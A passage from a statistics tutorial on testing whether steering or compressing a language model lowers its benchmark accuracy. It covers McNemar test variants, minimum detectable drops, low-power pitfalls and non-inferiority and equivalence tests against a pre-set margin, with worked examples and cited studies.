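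A continuity correction subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers. The corrected p-value is 0.127, almost the same as the exact one.

The mid-p version of the exact test counts only half the probability of the observed result. In Example A, the probability of exactly 32 losses is 0.028, so the one-sided p-value falls from 0.063 to 0.049. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.098.

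One can also run an ordinary paired t-test on the deltas, which are −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. This test is nearly the same as the chi-square version. Kübler and colleagues show that the variance of a single delta is the flip rate minus the square of the drop. Under the null hypothesis the true drop is zero, so the chi-square version uses the flip rate alone, which is 0.104 in Example A. The t-test subtracts the square of the observed drop, which gives 0.1034. The resulting t of −1.67 is close in size to the chi-square version's z of 1.66.

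| Version | Two-sided p-value, Example A | One-sided p-value, Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| Mid-p | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| Chi-square | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Paired t-test on the deltas | 0.096 | 0.048 |

None of the two-sided results is significant at the 5% level, but three of the one-sided results are. An analyst who tried all five versions and reported only the lowest p-value could claim to have found harm. The analyst therefore has to choose the version, like the direction of the test, before seeing the data. Reporting b and c also helps, because readers can then calculate whichever version they prefer.

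The chi-square and exact versions of the test can give different p-values even with several hundred flips. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. Their accuracies differ by 0.46 percentage points. The chi-square p-value is 0.049 and the exact p-value is 0.054, which implies that one model was right and the other wrong on roughly 550 questions. The p-values fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, but both are so close to it that they are about equally weak evidence of a difference.

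### Is the exact test too cautious?

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against ever using the exact test. They calculated false alarm rates for two-sided tests at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, varying the success rate and how strongly the two outcomes in a pair were related. They enumerated every possible result instead of simulating, so the rates contain no sampling noise.

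| Version | Average false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0% |
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |

The exact test has a low false alarm rate, but it also misses more real effects. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p version and 42 for the chi-square version. In a test for harm, missed effects can make steering look safer than it is.

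The averages probably overstate the problem for language models. Fagerland and colleagues spaced their scenarios evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, which they acknowledge gives extreme rates more weight than those rates have in real studies. The exact test is most conservative at these extremes, because flips are rare when nearly all outcomes are successes or nearly all are failures. Their scenarios also had at most 100 pairs, while steering benchmarks often have several hundred questions or more. The exact test's average false alarm rate had already risen to 2.6% with 65 to 100 pairs.

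But adding more questions doesn't help if few of them flip. In one of the medical studies that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 22 of the 161 patients changed status, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

Fay, by contrast, argues for an exact test as a way to settle cases where the chi-square result depends on the continuity correction. In an invented dataset with 9 changes in one direction and 2 in the other, the chi-square p-value is 0.035 without the correction and 0.070 with it, while the exact test gives 0.065. But the mid-p value for the same data is 0.039, so the exact test settles the case only for someone who has already decided that its guarantee is worth having.

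If the questions are independent, the exact test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for any number of flips, but the mid-p version's rate can exceed 5% for some numbers. With exactly five flips, all losses, the two-sided mid-p value is 0.031, which is significant at the 5% level, yet five fair flips all go the same way 6.25% of the time. The overall false alarm rate can still stay below 5%, because the number of flips varies from sample to sample and the rate is well below 5% for many other numbers of flips. Fagerland and colleagues found that the overall rate stayed below 5% in all of their scenarios, but they did not examine one-sided tests, where the choice between the two versions matters in Example A.

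They also tested an exact unconditional test, which considers every possible table with n pairs instead of fixing the number of flips. It keeps the guarantee and had an average false alarm rate of 3.7%, slightly closer to 5% than the mid-p version. However, it is much harder to compute, and only one specialist package offered it at the time.

The exact test is a sensible default when wrongly concluding that steering does harm would have serious consequences, or when there are very few flips. With between 20 and a few hundred flips, the mid-p version is a reasonable choice for anyone more worried about missing harm. The plain chi-square version and the t-test are fine in larger samples, but with six losses and no gains on 500 questions, both give a two-sided p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact test's 0.031. There is little reason to use the continuity correction now that software can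 calculate the exact result instantly. With thousands of flips, all the versions give nearly the same p-value.

### Results from compressed models

Kübler and colleagues applied the one-sided exact test to compressed models, most of which store or compute numbers with fewer bits. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics and instruction following. For Llama 3.3 70B, they dropped the mathematics benchmark because of a scoring problem, leaving 20,282 questions. The p-values below come from adding up losses and gains across benchmarks, which is one of several ways to combine the results.

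| Model and compression | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Flip rate | Drop in points | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 70B, 8-bit integer weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.000013 |
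| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The second and third rows have almost the same flip rate but different results. With an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, 54% of the 2,283 flips were losses. A fair coin would produce an imbalance that large about once in 59,000 tries. With 8-bit weights and activations, just under half of the 2,201 flips were losses, and accuracy was slightly higher than before. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model has got worse, and even identical reruns can flip some answers.

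The 8-bit cache caused a smaller drop than in Example A (0.79 points against 2.4), and a smaller share of its flips were losses (54% against 62%). The evidence is still far stronger because there are 44 times as many flips.

Kübler and colleagues compared their test with two rules of thumb from earlier work by Dutta and colleagues. One rule counts a drop of more than 2 points as degradation, and the other counts a flip rate of 5% or more. The first rule flags none of the five versions in the table, not even the one with a 1.73-point drop. The second flags all three versions of the 8B model, including the one with no net loss, but neither version of the 70B model. The two 70B versions had 847 and 848 flips, yet one lost twice as much accuracy as the other.

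The last row supports the paper's most striking claim, that the test can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. The one-sided p-value of 0.025 is below the threshold, but the two-sided value is 0.0502, just above it. The one-sided test was a reasonable choice here, but a result that depends on it is modest evidence, much weaker than the evidence for the 0.61-point drop in the row above. (The chi-square version would give a two-sided p-value of 0.046.)

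### From compression to steering

None of these models was steered, but the test applies unchanged to steered models because its derivation doesn't depend on how the second model differs from the first. It requires a right-or-wrong result from each model on every question, and questions drawn independently from a pool. Kübler and colleagues also suggest using it to check for bugs in the software that runs a model. The 8-bit cache resembles steering in that it changes values the model computes as it runs, not the stored weights.

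The flip rates in the table are a poor guide to the flip rates to expect in a steering study, because compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged, while steering is meant to change it.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) erased a direction from a model's activations and measured its accuracy. The model, again Llama 3.1 8B, answered 1,273 medical questions. The direction was associated with a kind of reasoning failure in which the model often reaches the right answer but gets it wrong in a long chain of reasoning. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), while erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by only +0.3 points.

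A drop of 3.6 points is a net loss of about 46 answers. If the p-value came from a two-sided McNemar test, z would be about 2.6. Since z = (b − c)/√(b + c), roughly 300 answers would have flipped, or about a quarter of the questions. That would be well over twice the flip rate of the 8-bit cache. With a flip rate of 9% on the same number of questions, a 3.6-point drop would have had a p-value below 0.0001.

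## What does a non-significant result mean?

In Example A (invented), accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points under steering, and the exact McNemar test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.126. A p-value above 0.05 only means that a drop of this size would not be very surprising if steering were harmless. The same drop may be no more surprising if steering does real damage, so this result does not show that steering left accuracy unaffected.

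The 95% interval shows how much damage is still possible. It runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 5.2. The observed drop of 2.4 points is in the middle, so a true drop of 4.8 points fits the data about as well as no drop. In Example B (also invented), a true drop of 0.30 points on the judge's scale fits about as well as zero.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can get a non-significant result by using a small enough sample. This matters for steering because developers usually hope to find no harm, and the smallest test is the most likely to give a non-significant result. With 50 questions, at the flip rate in Example A, about five answers would flip, which is too few for a two-sided exact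 test to reach significance.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

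Altman and Bland's other example is streptokinase, a drug given after a heart attack to dissolve blood clots. Only 5 of 24 trials of such drugs (mostly streptokinase) found a significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise streptokinase's value because most of the trials were too small to detect the effect.

### The minimum detectable drop

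Power is the probability that a test detects a drop of a given true size. The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true drop that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Deriving it for answers scored as right or wrong takes three steps.

1. When the drop is small, the variance of a single delta is close to the flip rate, so the standard error is about √(flip rate / n).
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a drop when the observed drop is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
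3. Observed drops scatter around the true drop in a roughly normal curve, and 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true drop must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold.

Adding the two distances gives

minimum detectable drop = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(flip rate / n)

In Example A this is 2.80 × √(0.104/500), or about 4.0 points. The derivation uses the normal approximation. The exact test gives about 4.1.

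The test can detect smaller drops, but it misses them more often. In Example A, the test has about a 50% chance of giving a significant result if the true drop is 2.8 points, and about an 11% chance if it is 1 point.

The multiplier of 2.80 depends on the test. A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.64, which lowers the minimum detectable drop in Example A to 3.6 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual systems, uses a stricter threshold of 1%, so its multiplier is 3.42, which would make the minimum detectable drop in Example A 4.9 points. Treating the two runs as independent would raise the minimum detectable drop to 7.2 points. Across 40 pairs of models, Kotawala found that an unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test.

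For judge scores, the standard deviation of the deltas takes the place of the square root of the flip rate:

minimum detectable drop = (1.96 + 0.84) × s / √n

Example B has s = 1.2 and n = 200, so its minimum detectable drop is 0.24 points. Detecting a true drop of 0.15 points with 80% power would take about 500 prompts. Some papers give the minimum detectable difference in standard deviations so that it doesn't depend on the scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports a minimum of 0.28 standard deviations for paired t-tests with 100 observations. With s = 1.2, as in Example B, that would be 0.34 points.

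### Why more flips hide the same drop

Gains and losses cancel in the average, but every flip adds noise. If steering has no net effect, the typical gap between losses and gains is the square root of the number of flips, about 7 for 52 flips and 15 for 212. A net loss of 12 answers is therefore larger than the typical gap for 52 flips but smaller than the typical gap for 212. The table compares Example A with the two invented variants from the discussion of pairing, which have the same totals.

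| Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Exact two-sided p-value | Minimum detectable drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2.4% | 0.0005 | 1.9 points |
| 32 | 20 | 10.4% | 0.126 | 4.0 points |
| 112 | 100 | 42.4% | 0.45 | 8.2 points |

Lin (2026) encountered this problem in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* A model that answers questions about a long video usually sees only a few frames, and researchers have developed competing methods for choosing them. Lin compared several of these methods with evenly spaced frames, keeping the model, the questions and the number of frames (eight) the same.

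On 200 questions, one frame selector got 18 right that evenly spaced frames got wrong, and the reverse happened on 17. The half-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the selector has no effect. The flip rate was 17.5% (35 of 200), so the minimum detectable effect was 2.80 × √(0.175/200), or 8.3 points. Most gains that researchers report for frame selection are between 1 and 5 points, which a test of this size would probably miss.

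In Lin's four selection comparisons on 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect ranged from 8.3 to 10.4 points and was larger when more answers flipped. Adding a transcript to the prompt flipped only 7% to 7.5% of answers, so the minimum detectable effect was 5.2 to 5.4 points with the same number of questions.

Lin then used all 900 questions and drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the results. On the full set, one selection method was 1.2 points better than even spacing. The difference had the opposite sign in 35.8% of the subsets and was significant in only 2.8%. Even the full set is too small to reliably detect a difference of 1.2 points, since its minimum detectable effect for this comparison is 4.1 points.

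### How many questions are enough?

Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed for 80% power:

n = 7.85 × flip rate / drop²

Here the drop is a proportion, so 1 point is 0.01.

| True drop | 5% flip rate | 10% flip rate | 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 981 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 436 | 872 | 1,740 |
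| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions, while doubling the flip rate only doubles the number needed. MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions are enough to detect a 1-point drop if 10% of the answers flip. If 25% flip, as seems to have happened in Liu's steering experiment on medical questions, detecting the same drop takes about 19,600 questions, more than MMLU-Pro has.

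Studies often report that quantization, which compresses a model to fewer bits, reduces accuracy only slightly. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) point out in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* that such a report can mean either that the effect is small or that the test could not have detected a small effect.

The study compared four models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. Each pair answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons. If 10% of answers flip, the minimum detectable drop is about 4.0 points, and none of the 16 changes was that large. The largest was a 3.2-point drop for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. If 5% of answers flip, the minimum detectable drop is 2.8 points, which this drop would exceed.

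Zhuang and colleagues did not keep the result for each question, so they can't say which figure is right and could not run McNemar's test. The 10% is therefore an assumption. Kübler and colleagues measured a flip rate of 12.6% for 4-bit weights on a different model, along with a drop of 1.73 points. If those figures applied here, a test with 500 questions would detect the drop only about 19% of the time.

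The two 7-billion-parameter models each lost 0.4 to 0.8 points on each of the four benchmarks. Eight drops out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent (p = 0.004), but results from the same model on different benchmarks are not independent. Detecting a 0.8-point drop on a single benchmark would take about 12,300 questions if steering changed whether the model answered correctly on 10% of them.

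Zhuang and colleagues recommend stating the assumed flip rate and the resulting minimum detectable drop before running the test, then checking the assumed rate against the data. If the upper 95% limit of the measured flip rate is above the assumed rate, the analyst recalculates the minimum detectable drop using that limit. For Example A, the upper limit is 13.4%, which raises the minimum detectable drop from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Zhuang and colleagues suggest describing effects below the minimum detectable drop as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" instead of "small".

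### When almost nothing flips

The formula becomes unreliable when there are few flips, because the exact test then needs nearly all of them to go the same way. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that six one-way flips are 10% of a 60-task benchmark and concludes that smaller effects are "unreachable". An observed drop of less than 10 points can't be significant on that benchmark, but a true drop of that size can still produce a significant result. If steering truly lost 8% of tasks and gained none, about 35% of samples would show six or more losses. The true drop would have to be about 13 points for 80% power.

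*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum detectable effect for the exact test directly. The benchmark checks whether AI agents carry out only authorised requests, and each comparison uses 45 pairs of scenarios. For a given number of flips, the paper finds the imbalance that the test would detect 80% of the time. This imbalance is 12.4 points with six flips, 18.5 with ten and 42.4 if all 45 outcomes flip.

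When a comparison has five flips or fewer, no result could be significant, so Siu and colleagues list the minimum detectable effect as infinite. This applies to 20 of their 90 main comparisons. The data can still rule out a large effect. In one of these comparisons, none of the 45 outcomes changed, so the true flip rate is below about 6.4% with 95% confidence, and the net change can't be larger than the flip rate.

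### Power calculated from the observed drop

Some statistical software reports "observed power", which is the power the test would have if the true effect equaled the observed one. In Example A, the test would give a significant result about 38% of the time if the true drop were the observed 2.4 points. An analyst might treat this figure as extra information about how much weight to give the non-significant result.

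Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that for any given test the p-value completely determines the observed power, so observed power adds no information. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values correspond to lower power. With the tests used here, a clearly non-significant result therefore never has high observed power. Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending power calculations of this kind in 19 scientific journals.

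Observed power also ranks evidence in the wrong order. If Example A had 26 losses and 26 gains, accuracy would be unchanged, but observed power would be at its minimum of 5%. Someone who relied on observed power would therefore treat this result as weaker evidence of safety than a near-significant drop in accuracy.

Calculating power after data collection can be useful. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends power calculations based on observed effects, but agrees that they are often uninformative for a single test. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites warnings against extending this criticism to every power analysis done after data collection. The minimum detectable drop uses the measured flip rate but not the measured drop, so it adds to the p-value by showing how small a drop the test could detect.

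Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable drop as an upper limit on the true effect. In Example A, a true drop of 4.0 points would probably have been significant, but the non-significant result doesn't show that the true drop is smaller, because the confidence interval extends to a drop of 5.2 points. A true drop of 5 points would be significant about 93% of the time, yet it is still compatible with the data because the observed drop was fairly large itself. With 26 losses and 26 gains, the minimum detectable drop would be the same, but the interval would run from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8, which would rule out a 4-point drop.

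The minimum detectable drop is therefore best used for planning a test, and the confidence interval for interpreting the result. Showing that any harm is small requires a different kind of test, with a margin fixed in advance.

### Why significant drops in small tests are too large

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In a test the size of Example A, the observed drop must be at least 2.8 points to be significant under the normal approximation. If the true drop is 1 point, every significant drop overestimates it by a factor of at least 2.8.

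| True drop | Chance of a significant drop | Average size of the significant drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 3.5 points |
| 2 points | 28% | 3.7 points |
| 3 points | 55% | 4.0 points |
| 4 points | 79% | 4.5 points |
| 5 points | 93% | 5.2 points |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or a type M error (M for magnitude). When a weak test gives a significant result, it is probably because noise happened to push the estimate in the same direction as the effect. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes how researchers often mistakenly conclude that the effect must be strong to have shown up at all.

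When power is very low, even the sign of a significant result is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. Significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern when comparing language-processing systems. The exaggeration is worse when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller, or the two systems disagree on more items (more flips).

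Lin's audit contains a likely example. When the model saw only one frame of each video, a selection method beat the baseline by 10.0 points on the first 200 questions (p = 0.009). On all 900 questions, the gain was 2.7 points and no longer significant. Chance may not be the only reason the gain shrank, because Lin had developed the method on the first 200 questions.

An exaggerated estimate can also make the next test too small. Suppose the true drop is 1 point, and a first test with the flip rate of Example A shows a significant drop of 3.5 points. A replication planned around that estimate would use about 670 questions, but detecting the true drop would take about 8,200. The replication would probably show no significant drop, and researchers could then mistake the real 1-point drop for a false positive.

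## How can one show that steering does no meaningful harm?

An ordinary significance test assumes that steering does no harm, and weak data often fail to reject that assumption even when it is false. To show that any harm is small, the analyst has to assume instead that steering lowers accuracy by at least some chosen margin, and test whether the data rule that out. Weak data then make it harder to conclude that the harm is small, because a benchmark with few questions can rule out only large drops in accuracy.

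The margin is the largest drop one is willing to call unimportant. The method needs a margin because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A test can only show that the difference is smaller than some stated amount.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test takes as its null hypothesis that the true drop is as large as the margin or larger. It measures how far the observed drop lies below the margin, in standard errors:

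z = (margin − observed drop) / standard error

At the 5% level, the test succeeds if z is above 1.645. Equivalently, one can add 1.645 standard errors to the observed drop to get a one-sided 95% upper bound, and check that this bound is below the margin.

In Example A (invented), the observed drop is 2.4 points and the standard error is 1.44, so the upper bound is about 4.8 points. In Example B (also invented), the mean drop is 0.15 points on the judge's scale and the standard error is 0.0849. With 200 prompts, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 1.65, so the upper bound is 0.29 points.

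| Data | Margin | Upper bound on the drop | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 5 points | 4.8 points | 0.035 | Pass |
| Example A | 3 points | 4.8 points | 0.34 | Fail |
| Example B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 | Fail |

Whether the same 500 pairs of answers pass depends on which of the two margins is used. A fail doesn't show that steering is harmful, because the results in Example A are compatible with a true drop of 1 point, which is acceptable under a 3-point margin, as well as a drop of 4 points, which is not.

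A false alarm in this test means declaring a harmful vector harmless. If the true drop is exactly 5 points, a vector will pass a test with a 5-point margin about 5% of the time, and less often if the true drop is larger.

One should also choose the test's significance level in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, recommends checking the ordinary 95% interval against the margin. This test is stricter because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5%. In Example A, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 5.2 points, so the data would fail even with the 5-point margin.

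### Equivalence in both directions

An equivalence test is stricter because it succeeds only if the data rule out both a drop and a gain as large as the margin. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on both sides. In Example A, that interval runs from a loss of 0.03 points to a loss of 4.8 points, so the data also pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

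The non-inferiority test is better suited to a question about harm, because only a loss would count as harm. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, likewise replaced the two tests with one because only one direction was of interest. An equivalence test suits the claim that steering leaves a capability unchanged, because an unexpected gain would count against that claim. Such a gain might also be a sign that steering had changed the answers' format in a way that suited the scoring software.

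*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) examined how drug researchers decided whether two formulations of a drug were equally available to the body. In the power approach, they concluded that the formulations were equally available if a test at the 5% level found no significant difference and had an estimated power of 80%. Perversely, a better experiment can make it harder to show by this approach that harm is small. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the flip rate is that of Example A. With 500 questions, any observed drop up to 2.8 points passes, because only larger ones are significant. With 5,000 questions, only drops up to 0.9 points pass. Under the non-inferiority test, observed drops up to 2.6 points pass with 500 questions, and drops up to 4.2 points pass with 5,000.

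*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) introduced psychologists to the two one-sided tests procedure. Lakens recommends setting the equivalence margin before the study, based on the smallest effect size of interest.

### An audit of compressed models

Developers of compressed language models often claim that compression does no meaningful harm. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked what evidence they offer. Singh argues that a McNemar test, such as the one Kübler and colleagues use, can provide evidence of a difference but can't show that any difference is small, which is what a phrase like "near-lossless" means. Showing that requires a test against a stated margin.

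The audit began with 17 claims, from seven papers on compression methods, seven official model cards or blogs, and three documents from software vendors. One dropped out because the quotation on file didn't appear in its source. Of the remaining 16 sources:

- None stated a margin in advance. Ten made the claim in words alone, such as "negligible", and six cited a figure they had measured, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.
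- None released answers to individual questions for the benchmarks behind the claim, though three did so for other benchmarks.
- Five reported too little for Singh to judge whether they had used enough questions.

For the other 11, Singh applied a margin of 2 points and estimated the flip rate from similar models. Ten had used enough questions. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Its 1,838 questions would have been enough if the true flip rate were 11.9% instead of the assumed 13%. The audit therefore found that poor reporting was much more common than small samples, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

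Singh at one point used each source's own largest reported drop as its margin, and five claims appeared to fall short. When Singh returned to the 2-point margin registered before the analysis, the count fell to one.

Singh also used public records to collect 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The older group consists of community-made versions of models from 2023, and the newer group consists of a single vendor's releases.

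| Group | Comparisons | Equivalent within 2 points | Significant difference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| Newer | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

In most cases, then, the data can't show whether compression changed accuracy. One reason is that Singh counts each MMLU subject as a separate comparison, and a subject may have fewer than 200 questions.

Equal accuracy on a test doesn't always rule out a meaningful drop. In one comparison on 198 questions, a compressed model got 17.2% of the questions wrong that the original got right, and got another 17.2% right that the original got wrong, so their accuracy was the same. The upper confidence bound on the drop was still 6.9 percentage points, so the comparison can't rule out a drop larger than a 5-point margin.

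Singh proposes that anyone claiming equivalence should state a margin, run the paired test against it, report the flip rate beside the change in accuracy, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual answers. A steering study could do all of this without extra model runs.

### How many questions does it take?

The number of questions needed for 80% power is

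n = 6.18 × flip rate / (margin − true drop)²

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)² before rounding. Singh assumes a true drop of zero. At the typical flip rate for compressed models on MMLU, 14%, a 2-point margin then takes 2,164 questions, a 3-point margin 962 and a 1-point margin 8,656. Treating the two runs as independent would raise the first figure to 7,727.

The number of questions needed depends little on the benchmark's difficulty. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs only 749 questions for a 2-point margin because compression flips fewer of its answers, typically 4.8%.

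These sample sizes are too small for an equivalence test, which is what Singh presents them for. An equivalence test needs both one-sided tests to succeed, and with a true difference of zero the formula gives only about 60% power. Reaching 80% takes 39% more questions, or about 3,000 for MMLU. The ten evaluations that had enough questions by the published figures would still have enough. The published figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which needs only one of the two tests to succeed.

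Assuming that steering does no harm at all is optimistic, so the next table shows the results for a small true drop, with a flip rate of 10%.

| Margin | No true drop | True drop of 0.5 points | True drop of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 24,700 | Not possible |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,750 | 6,180 |
| 3 points | 687 | 989 | 1,550 |
| 5 points | 247 | 305 | 386 |

If the true drop equals the margin, the test passes only 5% of the time, however many questions are used. At the 25% flip rate estimated for Liu's steering experiment, testing against a 2-point margin requires about 3,900 questions even if steering causes no true drop.

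### Choosing the margin

A small margin takes more test questions, so it is always tempting to choose a large one. The best safeguard is to work out how a drop of that size would affect users. A 5-point drop from 80% accuracy means a quarter more mistakes, while the same drop from 95% means twice as many. If a model scores 30% on questions with four options, losing 5 points would leave it no better than guessing.

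The smallest difference that matters is harder to choose for judge scores, since few people know how much a quarter of a point matters. Pain research had the same problem with ratings on a 100-millimetre line. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers settled on 9 millimetres for lower back pain because at that difference patients start to describe themselves as "slightly better" instead of "equal". Similarly, one could show people pairs of steered and unsteered responses and find the gap in judge scores at which they begin to prefer one.

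Krishnamachari suggests tying the margin to a real requirement or a known noise floor. If rerunning the unsteered model typically moves its accuracy by half a point, users already put up with changes of that size. But a drop caused by steering doesn't average out over repeated runs, as rerun noise does. Rerun noise is also largest on small benchmarks, so a margin based on it would allow the largest drops on the benchmarks that provide the weakest evidence.

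Some variation is too large to serve as a margin. Singh compressed the same models five times with each of two methods, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst of the five versions ranged from 1.2 to 6.4 points. Steering vectors also depend on a sample of prompts and might vary in the same way, but such variation wouldn't make a 6-point loss harmless.

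The margin can also reflect what steering achieves. Losing 3 points of accuracy may be acceptable for a vector that stops a model from helping with serious crimes, but probably not for one that makes it sound friendlier. Raj's limits of 1, 3 and 5 points describe such trade-offs. But a non-inferiority test compares the limit with the upper confidence bound on the drop, not with the observed drop alone. With the standard error of Example A, an observed drop of 3 points has an upper bound of 5.4.

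When an earlier study has reported harm, the brain stimulation study describes another option, called "small telescopes". It sets the margin at the effect that the earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. For an earlier study like Example A, that would be about 2.2 points. Passing this test would show that the original evidence was weak, but a 2-point drop might still matter.

### When the margin comes after the results

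Any dataset passes the test if the margin is large enough. If an analyst calculates the upper bound of 4.8 points in Example A and then chooses a margin of 5, the data are certain to pass.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as judge. Several of their tests found no clear effect. For each, they report the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would have succeeded. Since these margins come from the data, they call them "exclusion bounds" and do not claim equivalence. For instance, giving both versions of a judge the same background facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude a change of 0.143 or more. Another bound was 0.427, which is so large that they consider the result inconclusive.

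An exclusion bound is still worth reporting when no one chose a margin in advance, because readers can compare it with their own margin. The method that gave 4.8 points in Example A still produces a bound above the true drop in about 95% of samples. That guarantee doesn't cover the judgement that 4.8 points is unimportant, because that number came from the result.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gives an upper bound on the effect when reporting a null result about altered activations. Eight open models were asked whether someone had interfered with their computation, and they scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ferrara reports that any advantage over guessing is below 0.0015, rather than only that it is not significant.

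Zhang and Yang's results also show that a margin on judge scores is meaningful only for a particular judge. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 as the judge raised the scores of the same research proposals by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores in Example B had a standard deviation of 1.5, a change of that size would shift them by 0.45 points, nearly twice the margin.

### A steering vector against sycophancy

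Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, ran a non-inferiority test on steering. Their vector was meant to make models less sycophantic, so that they would correct users who were wrong, but such a vector might make a model contradict users whether or not they were wrong. They therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right.

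Luo and colleagues decided in advance that steering must not lower the model's score for the correct answer by 0.10 or more when the user was right. They tested this margin with a 99% bound, which is stricter than the usual 95%. They scored each of two models in two ways, by its preference between complete responses (choice) and by the relative probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations (continuation).

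| Model | Scoring | Change when the user was right | 99% lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Choice | +3.063 | +2.791 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Continuation | −0.125 | −0.144 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Choice | −0.292 | −0.522 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Continuation | −0.130 | −0.152 | Fail |

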